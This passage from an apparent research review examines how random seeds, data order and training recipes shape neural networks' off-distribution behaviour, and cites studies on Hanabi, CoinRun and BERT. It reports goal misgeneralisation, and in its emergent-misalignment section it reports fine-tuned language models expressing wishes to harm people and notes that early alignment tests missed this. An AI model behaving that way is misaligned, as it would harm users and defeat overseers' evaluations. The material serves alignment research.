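Wider and shallower networks, a longer learning-rate warm-up and larger batches made training more stable, though combining the wider network with a longer warm-up still left barriers when a weight was changed at the very start. Adam and weight decay made training less stable, although they removed most of the effect of the starting scale in the experiments of Das and colleagues. A training setup can therefore make networks of every starting scale equally accurate and still produce different solutions when one weight is changed.

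Pre-trained networks tolerated changes orders of magnitude larger than randomly initialised networks did. Longer pre-training made a classifier more stable when it moved from one image set to another. Classifiers were also more stable moving from the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 to the 10 classes of CIFAR-10 than in the other direction.

Language models did not follow this pattern. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, from checkpoints after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pre-training. On two of the five language tasks, the longest pre-training led to the highest barriers. They saw a similar loss of stability in OLMo, a larger model, when they trained it on mathematics problems. They suspect the models had fitted their pre-training data too closely, but did not test this.

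None of these experiments involved an agent. They show that a network's exact starting weights can determine which solution it reaches, but the two copies usually reached similar accuracy, so the experiments don't show that the starting weights determine how well the network performs.

They also help to explain the near-zero correlations that Bjorck and colleagues found. Two starts that differ in a single weight are, in practice, equally good. If that difference can lead training to another solution, so can a different order of batches. Kwok and colleagues confirmed that networks sensitive to one small change were also sensitive to ordinary training noise. Paired runs with independent noise then diverge almost at once, and their shared start does little to make their scores similar.

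### When the outcome becomes predictable

If sensitivity falls during training, partly trained weights should predict the outcome better than random ones. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, tested both kinds of starting weights in the same system. They trained 278 small transformers on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models differed only in their seed, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between lines joining cities. The fine-tuning examples never mixed cities in the Americas with cities elsewhere, but the test examples did.

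The final pre-training losses were all within a 5% band, but accuracy on the test ranged from 7% to 50%. Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen pre-trained models ten times each, with different seeds. The choice of pre-trained model, which sets the starting weights for fine-tuning, explained 74% of the variance in accuracy. It explained 90% in a smaller set of seven models chosen to cover the full range of results.

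The result was the opposite for the random weights before pre-training. Yang and Park paired the starting weights of ten seeds with each seed's data order and trained a model on each of the 100 combinations. A seed's original accuracy had a correlation of −0.12 with the average accuracy of its starting weights under the other data orders, and 0.02 with the average accuracy of its data order under the other starting weights. The best seed reached about 41% with its own combination, but its starting weights averaged only 15% with other data orders. The best new combination reached 36%, although the two seeds it drew from had scored 30% and 25%.

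Ten seeds with one run per combination can't rule out a modest separate effect of the starting weights. But the pattern resembles the coin example, in which the result depends on the combination.

The ranking of the models also emerged well before pre-training ended. Yang and Park fine-tuned 266 of them from the checkpoint where each first reached the same loss, which took some models 230,000 steps and others the full 656,000. Accuracy from these checkpoints correlated at 0.84 with accuracy after complete pre-training.

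## Whether agents that score alike behave alike

Robots A and B in the first example walked equally far on a flat floor, but only B could walk on a slope. They were imaginary, so they don't show how often training produces such pairs. Several teams have looked for real pairs by training many copies of an agent or a language model, checking that the copies score about the same, and comparing what they do in situations that training did not cover.

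### What high and low path dependence predict

The Alignment Forum essay on path dependence contrasts two extremes. When path dependence is high, small changes in training can cause large changes in off-distribution behaviour, and what a model learns early tends to last. When it is low, almost every training run leads to the same behaviour, and late training can wipe out structures that looked stable for a long time.

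The degree of path dependence matters to anyone who wants to shape a model's goals. Suppose engineers test a half-trained model and find that it answers honestly. With high path dependence, the finished model will probably be honest too, and an early intervention, such as showing the model certain examples first, could have a lasting effect. But a second laboratory with a slightly different training recipe might produce a model with different goals. With low path dependence, early tests reveal little about the finished model and early interventions have little lasting effect, but the two laboratories' models would behave alike. Researchers could then try to predict a model's goals from general tendencies of neural networks, such as a preference for simple solutions, without following training stage by stage.

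High path dependence combines several claims that experiments can check separately:

- Runs with different seeds behave differently off-distribution.
- Small changes to the training recipe change the finished model's behaviour.
- Tests of a half-trained model predict how the finished one will behave.
- Early interventions have lasting effects.

The essay suggests, only as a guess, that these claims are either all true or all false. But suppose nothing separates the runs until the last tenth of training, when each falls into one of two groups by chance. The seed would then matter a great deal, but a test at the halfway point would not predict which group a run will join.

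### The case for low path dependence

Researchers can find networks that fit the training data without training them, by drawing random weights repeatedly and keeping only the draws that classify every training example correctly. If trained networks behave like these untrained ones, the course of training can't have added much to their behaviour.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, made this comparison. Let $P(f)$ be the probability that random weights produce the function $f$. Among the functions that fit the training set $S$, the method without training finds $f$ with probability

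$$P_B(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)},$$

where $P(S)$ is the total probability of all functions that fit. Statisticians call this distribution a Bayesian posterior. Drawing from it directly would take impossibly long, so they estimated it with Gaussian processes, which describe very wide random networks.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained a million networks from different random weights to tell even from odd handwritten digits. They stopped training each network once it classified all 10,000 training images correctly, then recorded its labels for 100 test images. Two networks counted as the same function if all 100 labels matched. Of about $10^{30}$ possible labellings, a few tens accounted for 90% of the trained networks and also for 90% of the Bayesian posterior. A labelling's probability under training was usually within a factor of ten of its posterior probability. Results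 were similar with other optimisers and on clothing images and film reviews.

Different seeds can still lead to different networks. A trained network may produce any of dozens of common labellings, depending on the random draws. But training was found to produce each labelling about as often as chance would, so the details of training seem to matter little.

The evidence is strong for these tasks, but we can infer little from it about off-distribution behaviour. The test images came from the same source as the training images, and the trained networks got fewer than 2% of them wrong on average. The experiment therefore mostly compared how the networks handled a few difficult digits.

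The conference abstract *Same features, different encodings* describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately made networks learn three simple tasks either steadily or by grokking. A network that groks fits its training data long before it does well on new data. Both ways of learning led to the same features, but one network could encode them up to ten times more efficiently than the other.

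### The case for high path dependence

The main argument on the other side is that a feature learned early can remove the pressure to learn another. The two-weight model shows how. Suppose an agent predicts its reward in a video game from two signals, one for a coin and one for a wall, with weights $w_c$ and $w_w$. In training, the coin always lies next to the wall, and reaching it pays 2. Both weights then change at a rate proportional to the same error,

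$$2 - (w_c + w_w).$$

If the agent learns about the wall first and reaches $w_c = 0$ and $w_w = 2$, the error is zero, so it never learns about the coin. Likewise, if it learns about the coin first, it never learns about the wall. Both agents predict their training rewards perfectly, but when the coin is moved away from the wall, the first agent goes to the wall and the second goes to the coin.

Now suppose that in 2% of the examples the coin lies away from the wall and still pays 2. The loss becomes

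$$0.98\,(w_c + w_w - 2)^2 + 0.02\,(w_c - 2)^2,$$

which is zero only at $w_c = 2$ and $w_w = 0$. An agent that learned the wall first will now eventually switch to the coin. The switch is slow, however. The early preference fades about 200 times more slowly than the error on the other 98% of examples, so a short training run would still end with an agent that heads for the wall.

The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much of an agent's behaviour the data leave undetermined in real training, and whether that training lasts long enough to settle the rest.

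### Gaits that vary between runs

The best-known tests on agents and language models date from 2018 to 2022 and used systems far smaller than today's.

In 2018, Mania, Guy and Recht, in *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning*, trained simulated robots with a method cheap enough to repeat with 100 seeds per task. The policy is a single matrix of weights $M$ that multiplies the robot's observations. For each update, the method draws several random changes $\delta_k$, tries each one in both directions, and moves the weights towards the better results:

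$$M \leftarrow M + \frac{\alpha}{b\,\sigma_R}\sum_{k=1}^{b}\bigl[r(M+\nu\delta_k) - r(M-\nu\delta_k)\bigr]\,\delta_k.$$

Here $r$ is the return, $b$ the number of changes used, $\nu$ their size, $\sigma_R$ the standard deviation of the returns and $\alpha$ the step size.

The humanoid robot learned many different gaits depending on the seed, including hopping on one leg, walking backwards and moving in a swirling motion.

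The starting weights cannot explain these gaits, because every run began with all weights at zero. (This is possible because the policy has no hidden units that need to start out different.) The differences must have come from the random changes and the random events in the simulator. The unusual gaits appeared on seeds where training was slower, so these robots may not have scored as well as the others. The experiment shows that chance during training can lead to very different gaits, but it doesn't clearly show that agents with equal scores can behave differently.

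### Agents that fail with unfamiliar partners

The card game Hanabi is a clearer example. Players work together and see their partner's cards but not their own, so they have to exchange hints. A perfect score is 25. An agent usually learns by playing with copies of itself, which lets it develop private conventions about what a hint means.

The starting weights can determine which convention an agent learns. Suppose two copies of a policy each pull one of two levers and earn a point if they choose the same one. If the policy picks the left lever with probability $p$, the average reward is $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Its slope is $4p - 2$, which is positive above $p = 0.5$ and negative below it. Training therefore leads a policy that starts at 0.51 to always pull left, and one that starts at 0.49 to always pull right. Both policies earn a point every time when paired with their own copies, but never when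 paired with each other.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 agents with each of four methods, using four network designs and three seeds. They then paired agents from different runs.

| Training method | Score with own training partner | Score with partners from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| SAD, a leading method at the time | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
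| SAD with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores in the middle column are almost identical, so ordinary testing would not have shown a difference. One SAD agent gave a colour hint to make its partner discard the first card, while an agent from another run took the same hint as a request to play the second card.

The score of 2.52 overstates the effect of the seed, since many of the paired agents also had different network designs. Hu and colleagues report one published agent that scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in the seed. But they had selected this agent because it played well with unfamiliar partners, so the typical loss from changing the seed is probably larger than these 3 points but smaller than the score of 2.52 suggests.

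Their remedy, Other-Play, shuffles the names of the colours separately for each player during training, so a convention tied to a particular colour no longer works. It also improved play with people. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with an agent that had trained only with itself. However, Other-Play doesn't remove every private convention. In three-player Hanabi, according to *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), its agents scored 23.98 with their training partners but 17.36 with partners from other runs. The gap was much smaller for off-belief learning, which at its first level avoids conventions altogether.

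If two laboratories wrote their own versions of the same method, their agents might differ more than agents trained from two seeds of a single version. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested this with Other-Play in another cooperative game, Yokai. They wrote 22 versions that differed in details such as the learning-rate schedule, the number of layers and the scheme for drawing the starting weights, and trained each with eight seeds. They discarded the 11 versions whose agents played poorly even with their own partners. Among the rest, agents scored 4.89 on average with partners from other seeds of the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. In this case, small changes to the method mattered no more than a change of seed. Other-Play is designed to suppress arbitrary conventions, though, so an ordinary training method might give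 a different result.

### Agents that learn the wrong goal

The example of the coin and the wall comes from an experiment by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skill but pursues a goal that its designers did not intend.

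The training data did not distinguish between reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level, so different seeds could have led to different goals. But Langosco and colleagues found that agents trained from several seeds learned the same wrong goal, which was to run to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication by a second group, whose agents did the same. This is evidence for low path dependence, because the goal seems to have come from a general tendency of these networks rather than from the seed. "Move right" may be easier for them to learn than "find the coin".

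More varied training data changed the agents' goal, as in the two-weight model. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved their behaviour. In the replication, agents trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in the level.

Even within one agent that scored well, the actor and the critic learned different things from the same experience. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end passable, the actor walked through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, but the critic gave the highest value to standing next to the wall.

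In a second task, agents learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When they later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, they went to the gem in 89% of cases. Their choices seemed to depend more on colour than on shape, and this too was consistent across seeds.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that this agreement depended on the colours used in the test. They simplified the maze to cut an agent's training time from 40 hours to 40 minutes, then trained more than 1,000 agents. In one experiment, 100 agents differed only in the seed, which set their starting weights and their training mazes. Most preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as before. But when the line was green, many chose the line and others chose the gem. Most of the agents still navigated well.

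The explanation is that screens make yellow by mixing red and green light. The agent receives red, green and blue as three separate grids of numbers, so it can find a yellow line through the red grid, the green grid or both. An agent that relies on green will choose a green line, and one that relies on red will prefer the yellow gem. When the mazes had plain black backgrounds, the agents split about evenly between a red line and a green one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think the textured backgrounds in the original experiment favoured the red grid, which would explain why the original seeds agreed.

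So these agents had all learned to reach yellow lines, but in different ways that the first test happened not to reveal. The choice of grid doesn't explain everything. An agent's preference between red and green lines accounted for 56% of the variance in its choice between the gem and the red line.

Among 512 agents that learned to reach a white line, only one highly skilled agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If one seed in 512 leads to such an agent, a researcher who trains ten agents has a 2% chance of seeing one, and would need to train about 1,500 for a 95% chance. Ramanauskas and Şimşek ask whether similar outliers exist among the largest AI models, which are too expensive to train that many times.

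### A hundred copies of BERT

Language models that score alike can also behave very differently. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. All copies started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the small classifier on top.

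The copies behaved very similarly on new sentence pairs of the same kind as in training. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and on average two copies gave the same answer for 93.1% of the sentence pairs.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, which is designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words. This fails when the subject and object change places, since "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". The copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on such pairs, and from 4% to 76% in another of the test's 30 categories.

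The copies had reasonably consistent accuracy on five of the six main groups of examples in HANS. The large differences appeared in the sixth, where the word-matching shortcut gives the wrong answer. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later research found that copies that relied on the shortcut lay in separate basins of the loss from copies that did not.

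This result is compatible with that of Mingard and colleagues. Both studies found close agreement on test data that resembled the training data, but McCoy and colleagues also tested sentences where a shortcut and the correct rule give different answers. One participant in the forum debate similarly concluded from the BERT study that path dependence is low for the loss but moderate to high for particular behaviours. The study does not show whether the classifier's starting weights or the order of the examples mattered more, because both changed in every run.

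Runs can also fall into distinct groups. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) covers models trained on addition and tested on longer numbers than those in training. At many model sizes, runs with different seeds formed one cluster that did well and another that did badly. If half the runs score 90% and half score 10%, no run scores near the 50% average. A researcher who trains one model of each size might also see a sudden jump in ability only because one model landed in the low cluster and the next larger one landed in the high cluster.

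### Fine-tuning that causes broad misalignment

Much of the recent evidence on seeds comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained on a narrow bad behaviour also behaves badly in unrelated situations. For example, some models trained to write insecure code later produce text expressing a wish to harm people.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, with two seeds each. The models then completed 240 sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and another language model rated the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. The table shows how many points lower the models trained on insecure code scored. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

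| Model | Seed 100 | Seed 200 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00* |

The first two models in the table became misaligned with both seeds, and the other three with only one. The seven models not in the table showed no consistent effect. A researcher who used a single seed could therefore have reached the wrong conclusion about three of the 12 models.

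The seeds differ less than the number of significant results suggests. Llama's results of 0.99 and 2.06 are in the same direction, although the first fell short of significance. Seed 200 also gave the larger effect in all five models. If each model were equally likely to show the larger effect under either seed, all five would agree only one time in 16. Something the models shared under seed 200, such as the order of the examples, might explain the agreement, but two seeds are too few to tell.

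Schreiber and Goldstein also tested the models during training and found that misalignment appeared late. Both DeepSeek-V3.1 runs were still aligned at step 8 of 40, when they had already learned at least 93% of the coding task. Qwen3-235B stayed aligned until step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. Every model that later became misaligned would have passed an alignment test at step 8. Stopping training early therefore prevents the misalignment, but passing an early test does not guarantee that the finished model will be aligned.

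In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice using several learning-rate schedules, including some that repeatedly lowered and raised the rate to try to move the model to a different solution. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better alignment than the other. The largest such advantage was small, and it shrank as they tested the models on more questions. This suggests that the model's alignment depended more on how well it had learned the bad advice than on the path it took during training.

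The state of the model before fine-tuning mattered somewhat. Zhang and colleagues used that earlier model's internal signals on each test question to predict 20% to 50% of the variance in how harmless the fine-tuned model's answers would be.

Emergent misalignment also does not look like a permanent change of goals. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it depended heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data. At first, a few aligned examples appeared to remove it almost immediately. After the experimenters normalised the data without changing its meaning, models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. When a model changes this easily, its behaviour depends more on its most recent data than on its early history.

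All these comparisons of misalignment use an overall score, which can hide differences. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour separately across eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could have very different mixes of these behaviours. Domingues and colleagues compared models and datasets, not seeds, but two seeds with equal overall scores could differ in the same way.

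### The same data in a different order

Changing the order of the data is a direct test of path dependence, because the data and the objective stay the same. A short calculation shows why order matters at all. Suppose a model takes one step on source A and then one on source B. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the slopes of the two losses at the starting weights $\theta_0$, and let the matrices $H_A$ and $H_B$ describe how the slopes change as the weights move. After the step on A, the slope for B is no longer $g_B$ but about $g_B - \eta H_B g_A$. The model therefore ends at

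$$\theta_{AB} \approx \theta_0 - \eta g_A - \eta g_B + \eta^2 H_B g_A.$$

Swapping A and B and subtracting gives

$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \approx \eta^2\,(H_B g_A - H_A g_B).$$

For example, let source A pull a single weight towards 0 with loss $\tfrac12 w^2$, and source B pull it towards 1 with loss $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$. Starting from $w = 0.5$ with $\eta = 0.1$ and taking one step on each source, training on A first ends at 0.505 and training on B first ends at 0.495, so the later source has slightly more influence.

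Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, used this formula to detect the order of training in four language models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Given two copies that had taken one step on each source in opposite orders, the formula identified which was which in 92% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The method needs both copies and both sources, and the trace fades with further training. The differences in weights and loss are also very small. Sweeney shows that the order can be detected, but not that it changes how a finished model behaves.

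The order of the training data can affect behaviour over a whole pre-training run. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares several orders in models with 14 to 410 million weights. Starting with texts that contain a wide variety of verbs raised accuracy on one kind of grammar question by about 9 percentage points on average. The gain was largest in the smallest models, and there was none at 410 million weights. Ordering texts by the age at which people learn the words gave no consistent benefit. *Commute Your Domains* (2025) also reports that changing only the order of the datasets changed the results of multilingual pre-training.

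Order can matter, but these results don't suggest that it usually has a large and lasting effect. The benefit was missing at 410 million weights, so the effects may not carry over to current models, which are hundreds or thousands of times larger.

### Do agreeing seeds rule out path dependence?

If 1,000 random seeds all lead to the same behaviour, the chance that another would lead elsewhere is probably below 0.3%. But engineers who intervene in training do not choose at random. One participant in the forum debate argued that a simple intervention can easily produce an outcome that random starts would reach only once in $10^{15}$ tries. This amounts to about 50 bits of selection, since $2^{50} \approx 10^{15}$.

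In the participant's small demonstration, a classifier with 500 units per layer trained for about 100 steps with a penalty on the size of its weights, and then without it. It learned a different boundary between the classes than a network trained without the penalty from the start, and the difference lasted for at least 5,000 more steps. Another participant agreed that such interventions probably work, so the two mostly disagreed about the term. The second participant would not call this path dependence, because the path makes no difference in runs that nobody interferes with.

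The argument is sound, and the primacy bias is an example of it in agents. In Nikishin and colleagues' experiments, the particular random weights hardly mattered, but too much training on the earliest records had a lasting effect that a test varying only the random weights would have missed.

However, that intervention damaged the agent's ability to learn and did not give it a different goal. There is much weaker evidence that an early nudge can change a model's goals without reducing its skill. The learning-rate schedules of Zhang and colleagues did not have this effect. Randomly placing the coins in CoinRun did change the agents' goal, but it also changed the training data, which can change a model's goal even when path dependence is low. Agreement between seeds therefore doesn't show whether deliberate nudges work, and experimenters have to test them.

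### Is reinforcement learning more path dependent?

Another participant in the debate expected most safety-relevant path dependence to arise because an agent's behaviour affects its later training data. This does not happen in ordinary language model pre-training, so by this argument reinforcement learning should be more path dependent.

In Hanabi, an agent's starting preferences can influence which convention it learns, because it trains with a copy of itself. A slight preference for one convention makes that convention more rewarding. With a fixed partner, the agent would have to learn the partner's convention regardless of its starting preference.

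The loop is neither necessary nor sufficient for different seeds to produce different behaviour, though. The copies of BERT trained on fixed data and still differed by up to 72 percentage points in one category. The CoinRun agents collected their own data, yet learned the same wrong goal across seeds. The outcome seems to depend mostly on whether several behaviours earn the same reward and whether the network has a strong tendency towards one of them. The loop can then amplify a small initial difference, but if all the starting weights favour the same behaviour, it amplifies that behaviour in every run.

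None of these studies isolates the effect of the loop, because the agents and the language models had different tasks and networks. A direct test would take several sets of starting weights for the same network, train each set once on the agent's own experience and once on a fixed record of another agent's experience, and compare how widely the finished agents differ off-distribution under each method. The question also applies to language models, since many now train on reasoning they wrote themselves. Sweeney's experiments included a reinforcement learning objective but kept the model's responses fixed, so the order of training could not change the data.

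## Traces of random starting weights in language models

Many current agents are language models, so their policies began as random weights. Training on text, and later training by reward, then changed those weights. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Researchers who keep a copy of the untrained model can compare it with the trained one to check whether any trace of the random starting weights remains.

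### Untrained models have favourite tokens

*Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that untrained transformers predict some tokens far more often than others. The researchers fed the models sequences of random tokens and recorded which token each model rated most likely to come next. In a GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion weights, one token received 10.2% of the predictions when the sequences were 1,024 tokens long. An even spread over the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would have given each token 0.002%.

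Seed 42 led to one favourite token at all three sequence lengths and seed 43 led to another, although both models used the same weights to turn tokens into numbers and back. The bias was much weaker in a small LLaMA-style model, whose favourite tokens made up less than 0.1% of the predictions.

The bias starts with the activation function. Suppose a ReLU unit receives an input $z$ from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. Because the unit blocks negative values, its average output is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.40, so even unrelated inputs produce outputs with something in common. Cosine similarity measures this. It is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. For two unrelated inputs to a wide layer it starts at 0, and after the ReLU it is

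$$\frac{E[\text{ReLU}(z)]^2}{E[\text{ReLU}(z)^2]} = \frac{1/(2\pi)}{1/2} = \frac{1}{\pi} \approx 0.32.$$

The random weights that follow determine the direction of this shared part. Li and colleagues prove that, in a simplified network, the similarity rises to 0.49 after a second layer and approaches 1 as more layers are added. With the tanh function, which treats positive and negative inputs symmetrically, the similarity stays at 0.

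Attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens, then strengthens the effect. An untrained model gives all earlier tokens nearly equal weight, so attention roughly averages them. The average keeps what the tokens share and cancels much of the rest. If $T$ tokens have a similarity of $1/\pi$ with one another and with those of an unrelated sequence, the averages of the two sequences have a similarity of

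$$\frac{T}{T+\pi-1},$$

which is 0.98 for 128 tokens. Real transformers dampen this because each layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. In a full 12-layer model, unrelated sequences had an average similarity of 0.46, compared with 0.25 without attention and practically 0 with attention alone.

The final signals for very different random inputs lean in the same direction, which depends on the seed, and tokens that match this direction get high scores. In 76 of 100 untrained models, the best-matching token was also the one the model predicted most often.

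### A weak correlation after training

Training on real text soon changes which tokens a model predicts, so Li and colleagues looked for a subtler trace. They took the 50 positions in the last hidden layer with the highest average values in the untrained model. For each position, they checked whether the random inputs that produced high values before training also tended to produce them afterwards. The correlation was small, but on average it stayed higher than the correlation with models trained from another seed.

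In an earlier paper, *SeedPrints*, the same team (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found an average rank correlation of about 0.006 between the token probabilities of trained and untrained models. The correlation levelled off during training instead of fading to zero. On Kendall's scale, which their test uses, this means that for two random inputs, the trained and untrained models agree 50.3% of the time on which input makes a given token more likely, compared with 50% by chance.

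Such a small effect is detectable only with many measurements. With 10,000 random inputs, chance alone gives a single Kendall correlation a standard deviation of about 0.0067, which is more than the effect itself. Averaging over 50 independent positions reduces this to 0.0009, and a correlation of 0.006 then stands out clearly. The SeedPrint test uses this to judge whether two models have a common origin:

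1. Feed the same random inputs to both models.
2. List the output positions with the highest average values in each model, and keep those on both lists.
3. For each remaining position, calculate the rank correlation between the two models' values across the inputs.
4. Run the same procedure on pure random numbers and test whether the models' correlations are higher. A p-value below 0.01 counts as a common origin.

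Li and colleagues trained four small LLaMA-style models from different seeds on the same roughly 10 billion tokens, in the same order. Comparing each model with its own starting weights gave p-values between $4\times10^{-10}$ and 0.003, while comparing it with another seed's starting weights gave p-values of 0.035 or more. The test also distinguished between the two kinds of comparison for four Qwen-style models. It made no mistakes on these eight models, but eight are too few to estimate its error rate.

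We learn less about random starting weights from the tests on larger models. For example, Meta made CodeLlama by training Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens, and the two models still matched with a p-value of 0.002. But Llama 2 was already trained, so the match shows that CodeLlama kept something from Llama 2's trained weights. It doesn't show whether any of that came from the original random weights.

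### How much weight decay would leave

AdamW is the usual optimiser for language models. If its weight decay acted alone, the starting weights would shrink to a fraction

$$\exp\Bigl(-\lambda\sum_k \eta_k\Bigr)$$

of their original size, as in the weight-decay clock of Das and colleagues. Li and colleagues publish a full recipe for a separate experiment with a 12-layer model. The learning rate rises to 0.0006 over 2,000 steps, then follows a cosine curve down to 0.00006 at step 200,000, with $\lambda = 0.1$. The warm-up adds $2{,}000 \times 0.0003 = 0.6$ to the sum, and the remaining steps add $198{,}000 \times 0.00033 \approx 65.3$. The exponent is therefore about $-6.6$, and 0.14% of each starting weight would remain.

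The models in the fingerprint experiments probably kept more of their starting weights. At this recipe's batch size, 10 billion tokens take about 38,000 steps, and a schedule of that length would leave 29%. Li and colleagues also found a cosine similarity of 0.58 between all of a model's starting weights and all of its trained weights. Some of that similarity does not come from the random draw, because trained models from different seeds still scored about 0.3. One likely reason is that certain weights, such as those that rescale signals between layers, start at the same value in every model. Even so, enough of the random weights may have remained in these small models to explain the trace.

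That explanation would not work for a model trained for 200,000 steps with the published recipe. A later version of the fingerprint paper, by Tong et al. (2026), reports that the trace remains detectable through large-scale pre-training. If decay removes nearly all the original weights, the trace must survive in the changes that training made.

The model that predicts $abx$ shows how this can happen. Suppose the correct product is 1, the loss is $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. Training from $(0.1,\ 0.1)$ ends near $(0.95,\ 0.95)$, and training from $(-0.1,\ -0.1)$ ends near $(-0.95,\ -0.95)$. Decay removes almost all of the original 0.1, but its sign determines which solution training reaches. Both solutions make the same predictions here, but in a language model they might not. Li and colleagues say that a theory of how the initial bias interacts with training is still missing.

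### Recognising a model by its text

The SeedPrint test needs access to a model's internal signals or its full list of token scores. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, asked whether a model can be identified from its text alone. They trained models with a billion weights on 100 billion tokens, then had three models at a time continue the openings of a million web pages. Two classifiers each tried to identify which of the three wrote each text, and guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. One used only word counts, and the other was a pre-trained transformer that could also pick up style and structure.

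| What differed between the three models | Accuracy from word counts | Accuracy of the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights (0.5, 1 or 3 billion) | 39.0% | 55.6% |
| Learning rate | 39.4% | 49.4% |
| Starting weights and data order | 44.5% | 46.1% |
| Strength of weight decay | 37.9% | 43.0% |
| Starting weights only | 38.0% | 39.9% |

A classifier would get 39.9% accuracy if it recognised which model wrote 10% of the texts and guessed the rest. For six public models from different developers, with different training data, the transformer reached 85.0%, equivalent to recognising 82%. The word-count classifier did about as well when models differed only in data order as when they differed in both data order and starting weights. It still beat chance when only the starting weights differed, so Suzuki and colleagues go slightly too far in inferring that starting weights do not affect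 word frequencies.

The traces faded with more training. In runs of a trillion tokens, the classifier became less accurate as training went on, both for models with different starting weights and for models with different data orders. Weight decay may have contributed. In the shorter runs, it shrinks the starting weights' contribution to about half its original size, and ten times as many steps at the same rates would shrink it to well under 1%. But weight decay can't explain why models with the same starting weights and different data orders also grew more alike. Suzuki and colleagues suggest instead that models trained long enough on the same data approach the same behaviour, which would explain both results.

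The models were also about equally capable. Three models that differed in starting weights and data order scored within two percentage points of one another on five of six reasoning benchmarks, and within four on the sixth.

### How similar different seeds become

Models that start from different random weights can become similar if they are trained on the same data. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) gave models 250 prompts and compared the 20 tokens each model ranked most likely to come next, reading the rankings from a layer near the end of the network. Three Pythia models of different sizes, trained on the same data but with no weights in common, shared about 13 of the 20 tokens on average. Fine-tuned models shared about 11 with their base models, and models with no known connection shared about 7. After correction for tokens that overlap whatever the prompt, the Pythia models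 and the fine-tuned pairs had almost the same overlap. Each of these two groups had only three pairs, but the result suggests that shared data can make models as similar as shared weights do.

*PolyPythias* (2025) studied seeds more systematically, adding 45 pre-training runs to the original Pythia models for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes. It found that task performance, internal signals and how the weights changed during training were largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. The seeds also changed the data order, so neither the stability nor the exceptions can be attributed to the starting weights alone.

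How similar two models look also depends on the measure. Earlier work often correlated the predictions of different seeds. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) points out that this correlation can be almost perfect for two models that differ greatly in how confident they are. The paper instead uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the measure behind the KL penalty:

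$$\text{conv}(s) = -E_{\theta,\theta'}\Bigl[\text{KL}\bigl(p_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid s)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here $s$ is the text so far, and $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights of two models from different seeds. Suppose one model gives two possible next words probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the other gives them 60% and 40%. Both rank the words in the same order, but the divergence is 0.23. Identical predictions would give 0. Researchers can also measure nouns, verbs and function words separately, since models could agree on "the" and "of" long before they agree on rarer words.

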